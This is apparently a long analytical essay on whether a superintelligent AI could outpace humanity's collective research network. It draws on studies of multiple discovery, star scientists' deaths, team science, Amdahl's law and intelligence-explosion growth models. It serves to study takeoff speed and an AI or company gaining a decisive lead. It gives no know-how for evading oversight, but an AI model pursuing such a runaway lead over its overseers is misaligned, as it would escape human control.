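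Chance works as follows. Suppose many people look for each idea, each with a small and independent chance of finding it, and let *μ* (mu) be the average number of people who find an idea in a given period. The share of ideas that exactly *k* people find is then

e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

which statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If *μ* is 1, nobody finds 37 per cent of the ideas, one person finds another 37 per cent, two people find 18 per cent, three find 6 per cent, and four or more find 2 per cent. Multiples are common in such a world, and most of them are pairs. Yet more than a third of the ideas remain undiscovered, so the existence of multiples doesn't show that discovery was inevitable.

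The formula also gives an estimate of how many ideas people miss. In Potter's sample, 38 per cent of the inventions had more than one maker, which corresponds to a *μ* of about 0.89 and means that people miss 41 per cent of the ideas. If only 2.5 per cent of discoveries are made more than once, as in the figures for ordinary science, *μ* is about 0.05 and people miss 95 per cent. These estimates are rough and probably too high, because people stop looking for an idea once somebody announces it, so fewer ideas are found more than once than would be otherwise. The model also treats all the ideas in a set as equally hard to find.

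If a machine made ten times as many attempts as everyone else combined, and each attempt was as likely to succeed as a person's, it would miss only about one in 7,000 ideas like those in Potter's sample. It would find 39 per cent of the more obscure ones in the time people took to find 5 per cent. It would also beat people to about ten discoveries out of eleven. So the assumptions that imply each human inventor is replaceable also imply that one prolific searcher would make most of the discoveries.

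This argument is weakest in assuming that the machine's attempts are independent. The lone players in Derex and Boyd's totem game often tried the same combinations as each other, and copies of one AI system might overlap even more. If so, ten times as many attempts would give much less than ten times the chance of success.

### From replaceable inventors to a weak superintelligence

If either Bell or Gray had been missing, other inventors of similar ability would have produced a telephone within months or, at worst, a few years. Bell's lead was short because Gray was about as able and had the same telegraph equipment. The 2015 commenter's claim, however, is about adding someone far more able than anyone already in the group. Comparing inventors to neurons doesn't help, because no neuron is a thousand times faster than its neighbours.

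People who invent the same thing independently don't get the idea from one another, but they do have access to the same stock of knowledge and tools. Lemley cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who attributes simultaneous invention to broad access to such a stock. This is better evidence that inventors recombine existing ideas than that they need a network, since a machine that had read the same material would start with the same knowledge.

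A fast searcher would gain most where each discovery makes the next one possible. Suppose ten inventions form such a chain, and the people in a field take five years on average to make each one, or fifty years in all. If one inventor leaves, a colleague makes the next invention slightly later and the total hardly changes. But a machine that searches a hundred times as fast as the whole field needs 18 days for each invention and six months for all ten. It would finish about half a century before the field does, even though every inventor in the field was replaceable.

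The slow-takeoff conclusion therefore follows only if the parts for new inventions also arrive slowly, from a source the machine can't speed up. Suppose each invention in the chain also requires a two-year wait for something from outside, such as a new material or the result of a long observation. People would then need seventy years for the chain and the machine would need twenty and a half, making it about three and a half times as fast instead of a hundred times.

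Some evidence suggests that missing parts delay most inventions. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a survey in which Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier. Potter found that most could not. Powered flight, for instance, needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines became available around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903.

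The post treats this as only a short delay, but some fifteen years is longer than many takeoff scenarios. The survey also considers each invention separately and takes the arrival of its parts as given. The light engine was itself an invention, and a machine that worked on engines as well as wings might have produced both sooner. Some inventions weren't waiting for a part, such as the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, which the survey says came long after they were first feasible. The survey can include only ideas that somebody eventually had, so it misses any that people could have had long ago and still haven't, which a fast searcher could start on at once.

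How long the parts of a discovery take to arrive depends on what they are. Wallace could have read Malthus in a few days, but he needed years of travel to see the species of the islands. Lilienfeld had the concept of a transistor but lacked the materials. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* adds that an invention also needs a market, which a clever inventor can't always create. Greater ability may shorten the wait only a little if the missing part is a material, an observation or a buyer, but if it is another idea, the machine can look for it itself. Multiple discovery would then be a reason to expect a fast takeoff, because it suggests that capable searchers often find an important idea soon after its parts exist.

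## How much single researchers, teams and contacts matter

Multiple discoveries give some support to the third premise, that one member's ability adds little, but they don't show how much is lost before somebody replaces a missing inventor. A few historical events come closer to an experiment, because they removed scientists from a network, or cut the links between them, for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's research.

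### When a leading scientist dies

People who work with a leading scientist tend to do well, but this shows little about how much the scientist helped them, because able people seek each other out. A sudden death ends a collaboration that nobody chose to end, so Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, used such deaths to measure what a star contributes to colleagues. They used criteria such as citations, grants, patents and early prizes to identify 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 per cent of the profession. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. These 112 had written papers with 5,267 members of medical faculties. The economists matched almost all of these collaborators with a scientist of similar career age and output whose own eminent co-author was still alive.

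After the death, the collaborators' yearly output fell by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison group, with papers in frequently cited journals given more weight. Part of the drop was papers the star would have co-written, but the collaborators' other work also fell by about 5 per cent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and the economists found no sign of recovery. As a check, they assigned false bereavement dates to the comparison scientists and found no effect.

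Output fell about ten percentage points more for the quarter of collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the star's than for the rest. Collaborators at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere, and it made no clear difference whether the star had sat on a panel that awards grants. Those who had only appeared with the star in the middle of a long list of authors, which in the life sciences usually means little contact, lost nothing on balance. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the other collaborators had lost a source of ideas. This agrees with Muthukrishna and Henrich's view that a collective brain makes each of its members more inventive. It also counts somewhat against the third premise, since one person's ideas were raising the output of dozens of others.

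The total loss was still very small compared with the whole of the life sciences. The average star had 47 collaborators. If each did 5 per cent less independent work, the field would lose the work of about two and a half collaborators in addition to the star's own, and that is a lot for one person to contribute through others.

The stars were also not far above their collaborators, who had published 88 papers on average to the stars' 140. More than a quarter of the collaborators and their matches were on the elite list too. The study therefore measures the effect of losing someone moderately better than the rest of the group. Collaborators of the most-cited stars lost about 11 per cent, while those of the other stars lost only about 3 per cent. The evidence for this difference is weak, but we would expect it if more able members contribute more.

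The main doubt is that the study followed only the star's co-authors, and other scientists may have done the missing work. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for those scientists in a 2019 sequel, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which examined the fields of 452 stars who had died while active. They defined each field narrowly, using software to find articles on the same topic as one of the star's papers. For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz published 12 papers as head of his laboratory in the five years before he died. The software found 72 articles related to one of them, which was about how budding yeast forms spores. The economists compared the resulting 3,076 fields that had lost a star with 31,142 fields around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

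Relative to the comparison group, collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the field after the star's death, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. Most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on its central topics but drew on other literature and seldom cited the star. The increase was largest among papers that later ranked among the most cited in biomedicine.

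These outsiders could have entered earlier, and the stars had rarely used official power to stop them. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars had sat on a grant panel and three had edited a journal. Outsiders entered most where the dead star had been most eminent, so the economists think they had been unwilling to challenge a famous figure. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because eminent stars may work in fields that differ in other ways.

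The sequel supports the third premise with respect to the amount of research, since fields did no worse after losing one of their best people. But it also implies that one scientist's presence had kept many others away from a topic for years, which is a lot of influence for one member of a network. The economists did not subtract what the newcomers would otherwise have written in their old fields, so the gain to science as a whole may be smaller than the gain to the field. They also warn against applying the result to pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or to particle physics, where a few enormous teams dominate.

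### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used the dismissals to compare departments that lost different shares of their scientists, and wartime bombing to compare departments that lost different shares of their buildings and equipment. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing stars did much more damage than other dismissals, which Waldinger attributes to stars attracting other successful scientists.

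In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger also followed, from 1925 to 1938, the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. He found no evidence that losing colleagues at their own university, even outstanding ones, made them less productive. The summary of another version, *Peer Effects in Science*, adds that professors benefited strongly from good co-authors and that PhD students did worse in weaker departments. The co-author finding deserves some caution because the published summary does not repeat it, but it agrees with what happened after the deaths of American star scientists. Established scientists seem to depend on a few people who share their interests, wherever those people work.

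These results are compatible because a department that loses a star loses the star's work and the good people who would have joined, while the professors who stay can carry on much as before. The long decline of a department overstates the loss to science as a whole, because a recruit who avoided one university probably went to another, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers abroad. The comparison would also be misleading if the regime treated the purged departments worse in other ways, such as by giving them less money.

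### When scientists lose contact

Losing contact with other scientists can do more damage than losing a colleague. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the First World War, and then a postwar boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies, cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. They compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, did less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

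The war also took students, money and equipment from both groups. The result would be misleading only if the fields that depended on foreign research suffered more from the war in some other way.

This is good evidence for the second premise, that invention depends on connections, but it supports the third less well. Scientists who had relied on the best 1 per cent of research lost about twice as much as those who had relied on the best 3 per cent. Much of the network's benefit therefore came from a small part of it, and a member who produced work of that quality would contribute far more than an average one. The war also mainly interrupted the supply of new papers, and a machine that could read every paper on the day it appeared would have this kind of connection without having any colleagues.

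Michael Andrews studied a more casual kind of contact in *Bar Talk*. When American states banned alcohol in the early twentieth century, saloons closed in counties that had allowed them, while little changed in counties that were already dry. Patenting in the previously wet counties fell by 8 to 18 per cent relative to the dry ones. The drop was largest in the first three years, and patenting then recovered. By then the inventors were working with different people and in different areas of technology, so the closures had a more lasting effect on the kinds of inventions than on their number.

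Lost conversation may not explain the whole fall in patenting, because wet and dry counties also differed in other ways, and Prohibition put people out of work and changed how much they drank. But Andrews found that patenting fell less among women, who seldom went to saloons, whereas a general economic shock would have affected them too. Patenting later recovered, which suggests that people can replace lost contacts within a few years. It is less clear what a machine would lack if it never had such conversations. It could find many facts in print, but if inventors went to saloons to hear about problems that nobody had written down, it would have to ask people or observe them.

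### Why researchers work in teams

Supporters of the collective view often point to the growth of research teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) covers 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Teams also received more citations than people working alone, and their advantage grew. In some fields, exceptionally influential papers had once come mainly from single authors, but by the end of the period they came mainly from teams.

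In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) found the same for inventions. Among more than half a million patents, those of lone inventors were less likely to be among the most cited and more likely to be among the least cited. Singh and Fleming's explanation is that teams reject more of their bad ideas and have more varied experience to combine. Rejecting bad ideas is a form of selection, which is the scarce part of invention in Weitzman's model of growth.

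In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed recent and popular ideas. They call work disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced its predecessors. By a similar measure, the outsiders who entered a field after a star's death did not radically disrupt it, although many of their papers were influential.

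These studies are weaker evidence than the studies of deaths and dismissals, because the researchers weren't assigned to teams at random. A scientist with good ideas can more easily get a grant and hire people, but may also prefer to work alone on a strange idea that no one will fund. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because larger teams know more people who might cite their work.

The best-known explanation for the growth of teams is the burden of knowledge, which Benjamin Jones set out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). He co-wrote the 2007 study and is not the Charles Jones of the combinatorial model. Each generation has to learn more than the last before it can add anything new, so people study for longer, specialise in a smaller part of the field, and team up with specialists in other parts. Consistent with this, Benjamin Jones found that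 American inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams.

Suppose a career lasts 45 years and learning a whole field takes 15. One person can learn all of it and still have 30 years for research. If the field grows until learning it takes 60 years, nobody can master it. Four people can each learn a quarter of it in 15 years, but none of them can judge alone an idea that draws on all four parts, so they have to work together.

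This reason for teams would not apply to a mind that could learn the whole field in a month. In his essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet also argued that training takes longer and fields become narrower as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that this happens because human brains can't hold everything and because every child has to start from nothing, since knowledge can't be copied from one brain to another. He saw little reason to expect the same of other kinds of mind. A mind without these limits would also not have to explain one specialty to another, and it might notice combinations that no specialist could see.

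A superintelligent AI could still benefit from colleagues for other reasons. Singh and Fleming suggest that colleagues reject bad ideas, and a single mind may be poor at finding its own mistakes however much it has read. Some knowledge also stays within the laboratories that use it. Azoulay and colleagues point out in their follow-up paper that if techniques remain partly unwritten long after their discovery, a close group of researchers may be able to control who enters a field. The burden of knowledge accounts for part of the human need for teams, but nobody has measured how large that part is. If it accounts for most of that need, the growth of teams over the past seventy years is weak evidence of what one machine could do.

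### A few people produce most of the work

Some researchers contribute much more than others, which might be a sign that individual ability matters. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications by chemists and physicists and found that the number of people who publish *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*², a pattern now known as Lotka's law. For every hundred people with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten.

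The law implies that a small share of authors write a large share of papers. If nobody publishes more than a hundred papers, 61 per cent of authors write only one, and they account for 19 per cent of all papers. The 6 per cent who write ten or more account for 45 per cent.

Citation counts also vary widely, even among star scientists. Of the 112 stars who died suddenly, the least cited had 435 citations and the most cited 38,941. Azoulay and colleagues also cite 1972 work by the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole, which found that only a tiny minority of scientists advance science through their published papers.

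Two equally able scientists can end up with very unequal output if one of them has a lucky start. A scientist who publishes a good paper early gets a grant, hires assistants and puts the assistants' work under the laboratory's name, which makes the next grant easier to get. The average star in the study had received about $11 million in grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

A small advantage in ability may also lead to a much larger one in output, because research requires several things to go right. Someone who is 20 per cent better than a colleague at each of ten steps, where the advantages multiply, will produce about six times as much. If most of the inequality in output arises this way, a further increase in ability would raise output greatly. If it comes mainly from luck and money, higher ability alone would help a machine much less. Counts of papers cannot distinguish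 between these explanations, and they don't measure how much the most productive researchers depend on everyone else.

### Very clever people and cleverer machines

Chollet argues that higher intelligence soon stops making a difference to what people achieve. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he writes that there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than someone with an IQ of 130, and that many of the most important scientists scored in the 120s or 130s. The physicist Richard Feynman reported 126, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, 124. Chollet estimates that roughly 50,000 people alive have IQs of 170 or more, and asks how many of them will solve any problem a tenth as significant as Watson's. He argues that if power rose in proportion to intelligence, these people would be solving the great problems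 and taking over the world.

The comparison doesn't account for how many more people there are in the lower range. On a standard scale, about 650 million people have scores between 120 and 139, around 13,000 for each person in Chollet's top group. Even if people in the top group were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower range would still produce about 13 great discoverers for every one from the top group. The scores are also doubtful. Few people score as high as 170, so there is little data to calibrate a test at that level, and Feynman's figure comes from his own report of a test at school.

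There is also some evidence against the claim that differences in intelligence above an IQ of 130 don't matter in practice. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children who took a university entrance test by the age of 13. Within the top 1 per cent, those with higher scores were more likely to earn patents and publish scientific papers as adults. Schools and universities may have contributed to this by giving the highest scorers more help.

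Chollet has a better point about power. Physicists who can do mathematics that almost nobody else understands do not run the world, and most people of very high ability lead fairly ordinary lives. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply, which consists of the names von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. All three solved major problems, but none of them took over anything, so the reply addresses only half of the argument.

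Yudkowsky's main reply is that all human minds lie within a very narrow range. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. It also could not have contained any complex new machinery, because of how people inherit their genes. Suppose a new mental ability requires ten genes and half the population has each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to build up such an ability. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mostly in small adjustments to the same design. Yudkowsky compares them to cars of one model with the same engine. The fact that the cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets doesn't mean that no human can, and in his view the abilities of the cleverest humans are just as poor a guide to what machines could do.

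This is a good reply to Chollet's inference, but it doesn't show that a better mind would gain great power. Yudkowsky's example of a large gain is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and culture may explain much of that difference. He also cites DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the game of Go in three days, but Go has fixed rules and gives immediate results.

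Chollet suggested that a scientist's own thinking may matter no more to a discovery than one transistor does to a chip. Crivello disputes this in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, asking why so few people achieve anything notable if everyone can build on the same past. Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, while professors had more time, more colleagues and better libraries. Newton did some of his greatest work at home in the countryside during an epidemic. Crivello concludes that civilisation moves as fast as its fastest member, because one person who pushes the frontier forward does so for everybody.

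Crivello's examples are weaker than they look. Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already published much of the mathematics of special relativity. Without Newton or Einstein, the frontier might have advanced almost as soon. Einstein's case does show that the professors did not lack good contacts. Crivello's conclusion also fits Henrich's model of skill, but it holds only as far as others can follow what the best performer has done.

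One able person can also outperform a very large group that is badly organised. Yudkowsky describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated in an online forum with help from four chess masters. Crivello adds that 1.2 million people playing one game of Pokémon together took 394 hours to finish it, while a child can finish it in about 25. Both tasks are hard to divide because each move depends on the one before it. Researchers can work on many problems at once, so a crowd of them wastes much less of its effort. Still, these cases are a reason not to judge a network's strength by its size.

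### What human data can show about greater ability

Returns to ability are the extra research output from raising a researcher's own ability or speed while all else stays the same. Within the human range, human data suggest that better researchers contribute more, both directly and through the people who learn from them, but that a field usually absorbs the loss of any one of them. The same data are compatible with very different futures once ability exceeds that range.

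Suppose the ablest researchers have twice the ability of ordinary ones. Output might grow in proportion to ability, or it might follow the curve 10*a*/(9 + *a*), where *a* is ability and ordinary researchers have *a* = 1. On the second curve, output can never exceed ten times the ordinary level.

| Ability | Output if proportional | Output if limited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary researcher) | 1 | 1 |
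| 2 (ablest researcher) | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

Among humans, the curves differ by less than 10 per cent, which is far too little to detect with measures as rough as papers, citations and test scores. But at an ability of 1,000, they differ by a factor of a hundred. The third premise requires something like the limited curve, and a fast takeoff by one system requires something closer to the proportional one. Since more data on human scientists would not settle the matter, we would have to know what makes the curve flatten, such as the time an experiment takes or the difficulty others have in following a result, and whether a more able mind could get around it.

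The data provide even less evidence about speed. Some people think faster than others, but nobody thinks a thousand times faster or can work for a century without ageing. The scientists who died, lost their posts or lost touch with their colleagues all had roughly the same number of working hours in a day, so their cases provide almost no evidence about a researcher who has many more.

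## What the claim implies for the speed of takeoff

Data on human scientists can't show how much a far more able researcher would contribute, but we can calculate what the 2015 commenter's claim implies under different assumptions. The result depends on which network the AI joins, how many copies of it run, and how much of the work depends on steps that more thinking can't speed up.

### One AI among twelve million researchers

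The claim is most convincing when the network is the whole world. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, counted as full-time posts, or some 12 million researchers in a world of about eight billion people. The number has been growing by 4.4 per cent a year, and Science|Business reported a UNESCO count of 8.8 million for 2018.

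Suppose that researchers' contributions add up, and that a superintelligence does the work of 10,000 of them. If it joins the world's researchers, total output rises by only 0.08 per cent. If it joins a laboratory of 1,000 people, the laboratory's output rises elevenfold. If its owner runs a million copies, they do the work of ten billion researchers, and the world's output rises more than 800-fold.

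An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI, and most of the 12 million researchers work on other things, such as drugs or crops. AI companies also keep many of their best methods to themselves. People who fear a fast takeoff therefore have in mind something closer to the laboratory of 1,000 than to the whole world. But every laboratory buys chips and uses methods published by others, so one that does its own work eleven times as fast may soon have to wait for other people to do theirs.

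The number of copies matters even more, because a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario that starts with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, who would add less than 1 per cent to the world's total. From trends up to early 2025, the paper estimates that the number of AIs companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because companies get 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and the models become ten times as efficient. At that rate, 100,000 AI researchers would become 12 million in about a year and a half. Under the paper's conservative assumption of fivefold growth, it would take three years. If copies of one system can divide up research as different people do, AIs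 that hardly matter at first could outweigh the rest of the network within a few years without any of them becoming more able.

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, objects to adding researchers up in this way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. If he is right, a million copies of a mediocre AI might not replace one brilliant person. But 12 million people might also fail to replace one superintelligence, and "worth 10,000 researchers" would have no fixed meaning. The AI might be worth ten people on routine problems, while no number of people might match it on the hardest ones. The size of the human network is therefore reassuring only if its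 members' contributions add up.

### Work that cannot be sped up

Adding up contributions also treats research as a single kind of work. In practice researchers spend part of their time waiting for an experiment to finish, a machine to arrive or another laboratory to publish. Let *s* be the share of the time that goes on such waiting, and suppose an AI does everything else *k* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

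1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a project takes 100 days and 20 of them are spent waiting, an AI that works a thousand times as fast as people would finish the other 80 days' work in about two hours. The project would still take just over 20 days, so it would be only about five times as fast.

| Share that must wait (*s*) | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 1,000 times as fast | Rest a million times as fast |
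|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*, no matter how able the AI is or how many copies run. This supplies the limit on one member's contribution that the third premise requires and the 2015 commenter never gave. It is a much better argument for a slow takeoff than the size of the world's research force. But the limit can be high. If only 2 per cent of research time is unavoidable waiting, research could still go almost fifty times as fast, and a century of progress would take about two years.

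In his reply to Chollet, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky guessed how much AI research would speed up in two scenarios. If AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast as now, with access to computers but no ability to do new experiments in physics or biology, he thought their research might go only 50 times as fast. If the researchers stayed as they are and their computers became a thousand times as fast, he thought progress would speed up by a factor of 5 at most.

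These guesses can't both be right if thinking and computing take up fixed shares of the time. To gain a factor of 50 from faster thought, researchers would have to spend 98 per cent of their time thinking. To gain a factor of 5 from faster computers, they would have to spend 80 per cent of it waiting for computers. Those shares add up to 178 per cent. If researchers spent 98 per cent of their time thinking, faster computers would speed up research by no more than 2 per cent. That is within "at most" a factor of 5, but he is unlikely to have chosen that number if he meant such a small gain.

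The guesses are consistent if thought can replace some of the computing, as Yudkowsky assumes. He expected the faster researchers to choose less ambitious experiments that would finish sooner and use less computing power. So *s* falls when waiting becomes the main limit on the speed of research, because people then look for ways to avoid it.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). If *σ* is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. If it is between zero and 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, but at 1 or above there is no such limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research with computing power and thought as the two inputs. If both have equal weight at the start, unlimited thought with computing power fixed can raise research output by a factor of at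 most 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), which is 2 if *σ* is 0.5, 8 if it is 0.75, and 512 if it is 0.9.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's two guesses fit a curve of this kind with *σ* at about 0.88 and computing weighted at about a third. On that curve, faster thought could speed up research at most about 4,000-fold, but a modest error in *σ* would change this figure greatly. Nobody has watched researchers think a thousand times as fast, so any estimate has to come from much smaller changes in the balance between people and computers.

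### When ideas become harder to find

Research also changes as it goes on, because people find the easy ideas first. Charles Jones allowed for this in 1995 in an equation that many recent models of takeoff use. The philosopher Toby Ord sets it out in this form (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*):

*Ȧ* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is the level of technology, and *Ȧ* is how fast it rises.
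- *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* (delta) is how productive each one is.
- *λ* (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for parallel effort. Economists call this "stepping on toes", because people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. If *λ* is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress 1.68 times as fast.
- *β* (beta), which is above zero, allows for ideas becoming harder to find, or "fishing out". If *β* is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves each time technology doubles.

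With *λ* at 0.75, the superintelligence speeds up progress in the laboratory of 1,000 sixfold instead of elevenfold, and a million copies speed up the world's progress about 155-fold instead of more than 800-fold. Duplicated work reduces the gains, but they remain very large. Because the penalty applies to minds working in parallel, one mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would lose less to duplication than 10,000 copies would, since it would not have to repeat its own work.

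The equation can become explosive once AI does the research itself. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*λ*, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^*β*. Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.75 and the first doubling takes a year. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes 16 per cent less time than the one before, and the tenth takes eleven weeks. If *β* is 1, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer, and the tenth takes almost five years.

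Recent models put the real values close to the boundary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes both kinds of diminishing returns and gives roughly even odds that software progress would accelerate in this way. But its main conclusion doesn't depend on acceleration. It calculates that the world could make a century's progress in a decade if research effort grew 600-fold over that decade, and even in its conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold.

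The calculation assumes that AI researchers can do everything human researchers do. Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. By the bottleneck formula, that is impossible if more than a tenth of the work has to wait for something other than thinking, no matter how much the AIs think. The paper allows for experiments and equipment by requiring ten times as much thinking, but extra thinking helps only if it can replace some of the waiting.

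Tadepalli deals with part of this problem by assuming that AI can perform only some research tasks and people must do the rest. If *s* is the share of tasks that only people can do, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most (1/*s*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)) times what people could achieve alone. Here *σ* measures how far extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. If *σ* is zero, the limit is 1/*s*, as before. If people still had to do a fifth of the tasks, the limit would be about 62-fold with Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *σ*, compared with fivefold when *σ* is zero.

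In this model, progress accelerates only if AI takes over tasks and becomes more efficient fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that has to exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them, so it was usually a tighter limit than AI's dependence on people.

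This counts against the 2015 commenter, but less strongly than the figure of 80 per cent suggests. Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over tasks using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a software or research task can be before AI usually fails at it. Testers can only use tasks with a clear beginning and end. If much of the human contribution consists of choosing problems or getting other people to cooperate, the measurements would miss it. His model also leaves out the computing power companies need for training and experiments. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and he names this as the largest uncertainty in his result.

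Ord raises a different problem: every round of improvement takes time. In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let them make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that growth can become infinite only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely because companies need time to train models and make chips.

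Takeoff could still be fast even if each round had a minimum length. If no round in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, the first four doublings would take three years and nine months, and after that speed would rise sixteenfold every year. Takeoff would be slow only if each round took years or achieved little. Waiting for other members of a network could slow takeoff in this way if every round needed something new from them.

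If invention is collective, takeoff can even be faster in these models. Ord considers a population of AI researchers who benefit a little from each other's work, so that each one's productivity grows with the logarithm of their number. Each member of a population of a million is then twice as productive as each member of a population of a thousand. If all of them work on increasing their number, the population grows faster than exponentially. It might go from a thousand to a million in one period, and from a million to a trillion in the next. Henrich and Muthukrishna's collective brain would therefore take off sooner than a group whose members worked alone, provided that its members were AIs that could multiply.

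Ord also points out that *A* in such models usually measures efficiency, not intelligence. The models describe an explosion in the amount of labour, which doesn't require any AI researcher to become cleverer than a person. They therefore fit the commenter's view that the number of researchers matters more than individual genius, but they still predict an explosion about half the time.

### Why progress might stay shared

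In the 2008 exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that progress would be shared because innovations leak. Chimpanzees couldn't copy the improved brains of early humans, because useful genes seldom pass from one species to another. Farming and industry spread more evenly, since people could see and imitate what their neighbours were doing. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leaks, shared standards and a need for other firms' products reduce the lead. It grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices.

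Hanson tested the idea of a runaway leader against the case of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team spent years building such tools, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks that even seeing modern software would not have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

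Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but left the thinking to them, while an AI that did research would do some of the thinking itself. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he accepted Hanson's factors but added another, how quickly a competitor can feed its output back into its own work. An AI company with millions of customers would also have the large community that Engelbart lacked, though his failure does show that a brilliant design and an early start aren't enough for a takeoff.

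Yudkowsky also replied that people couldn't use a leaked improvement to an AI's mind, since nobody can install a better learning algorithm in a human brain. This is true, but a rival company could install the improvement in its own AI. Leaks could therefore prevent one company from getting far ahead of the others, even if the leaks didn't help people keep up with AI.

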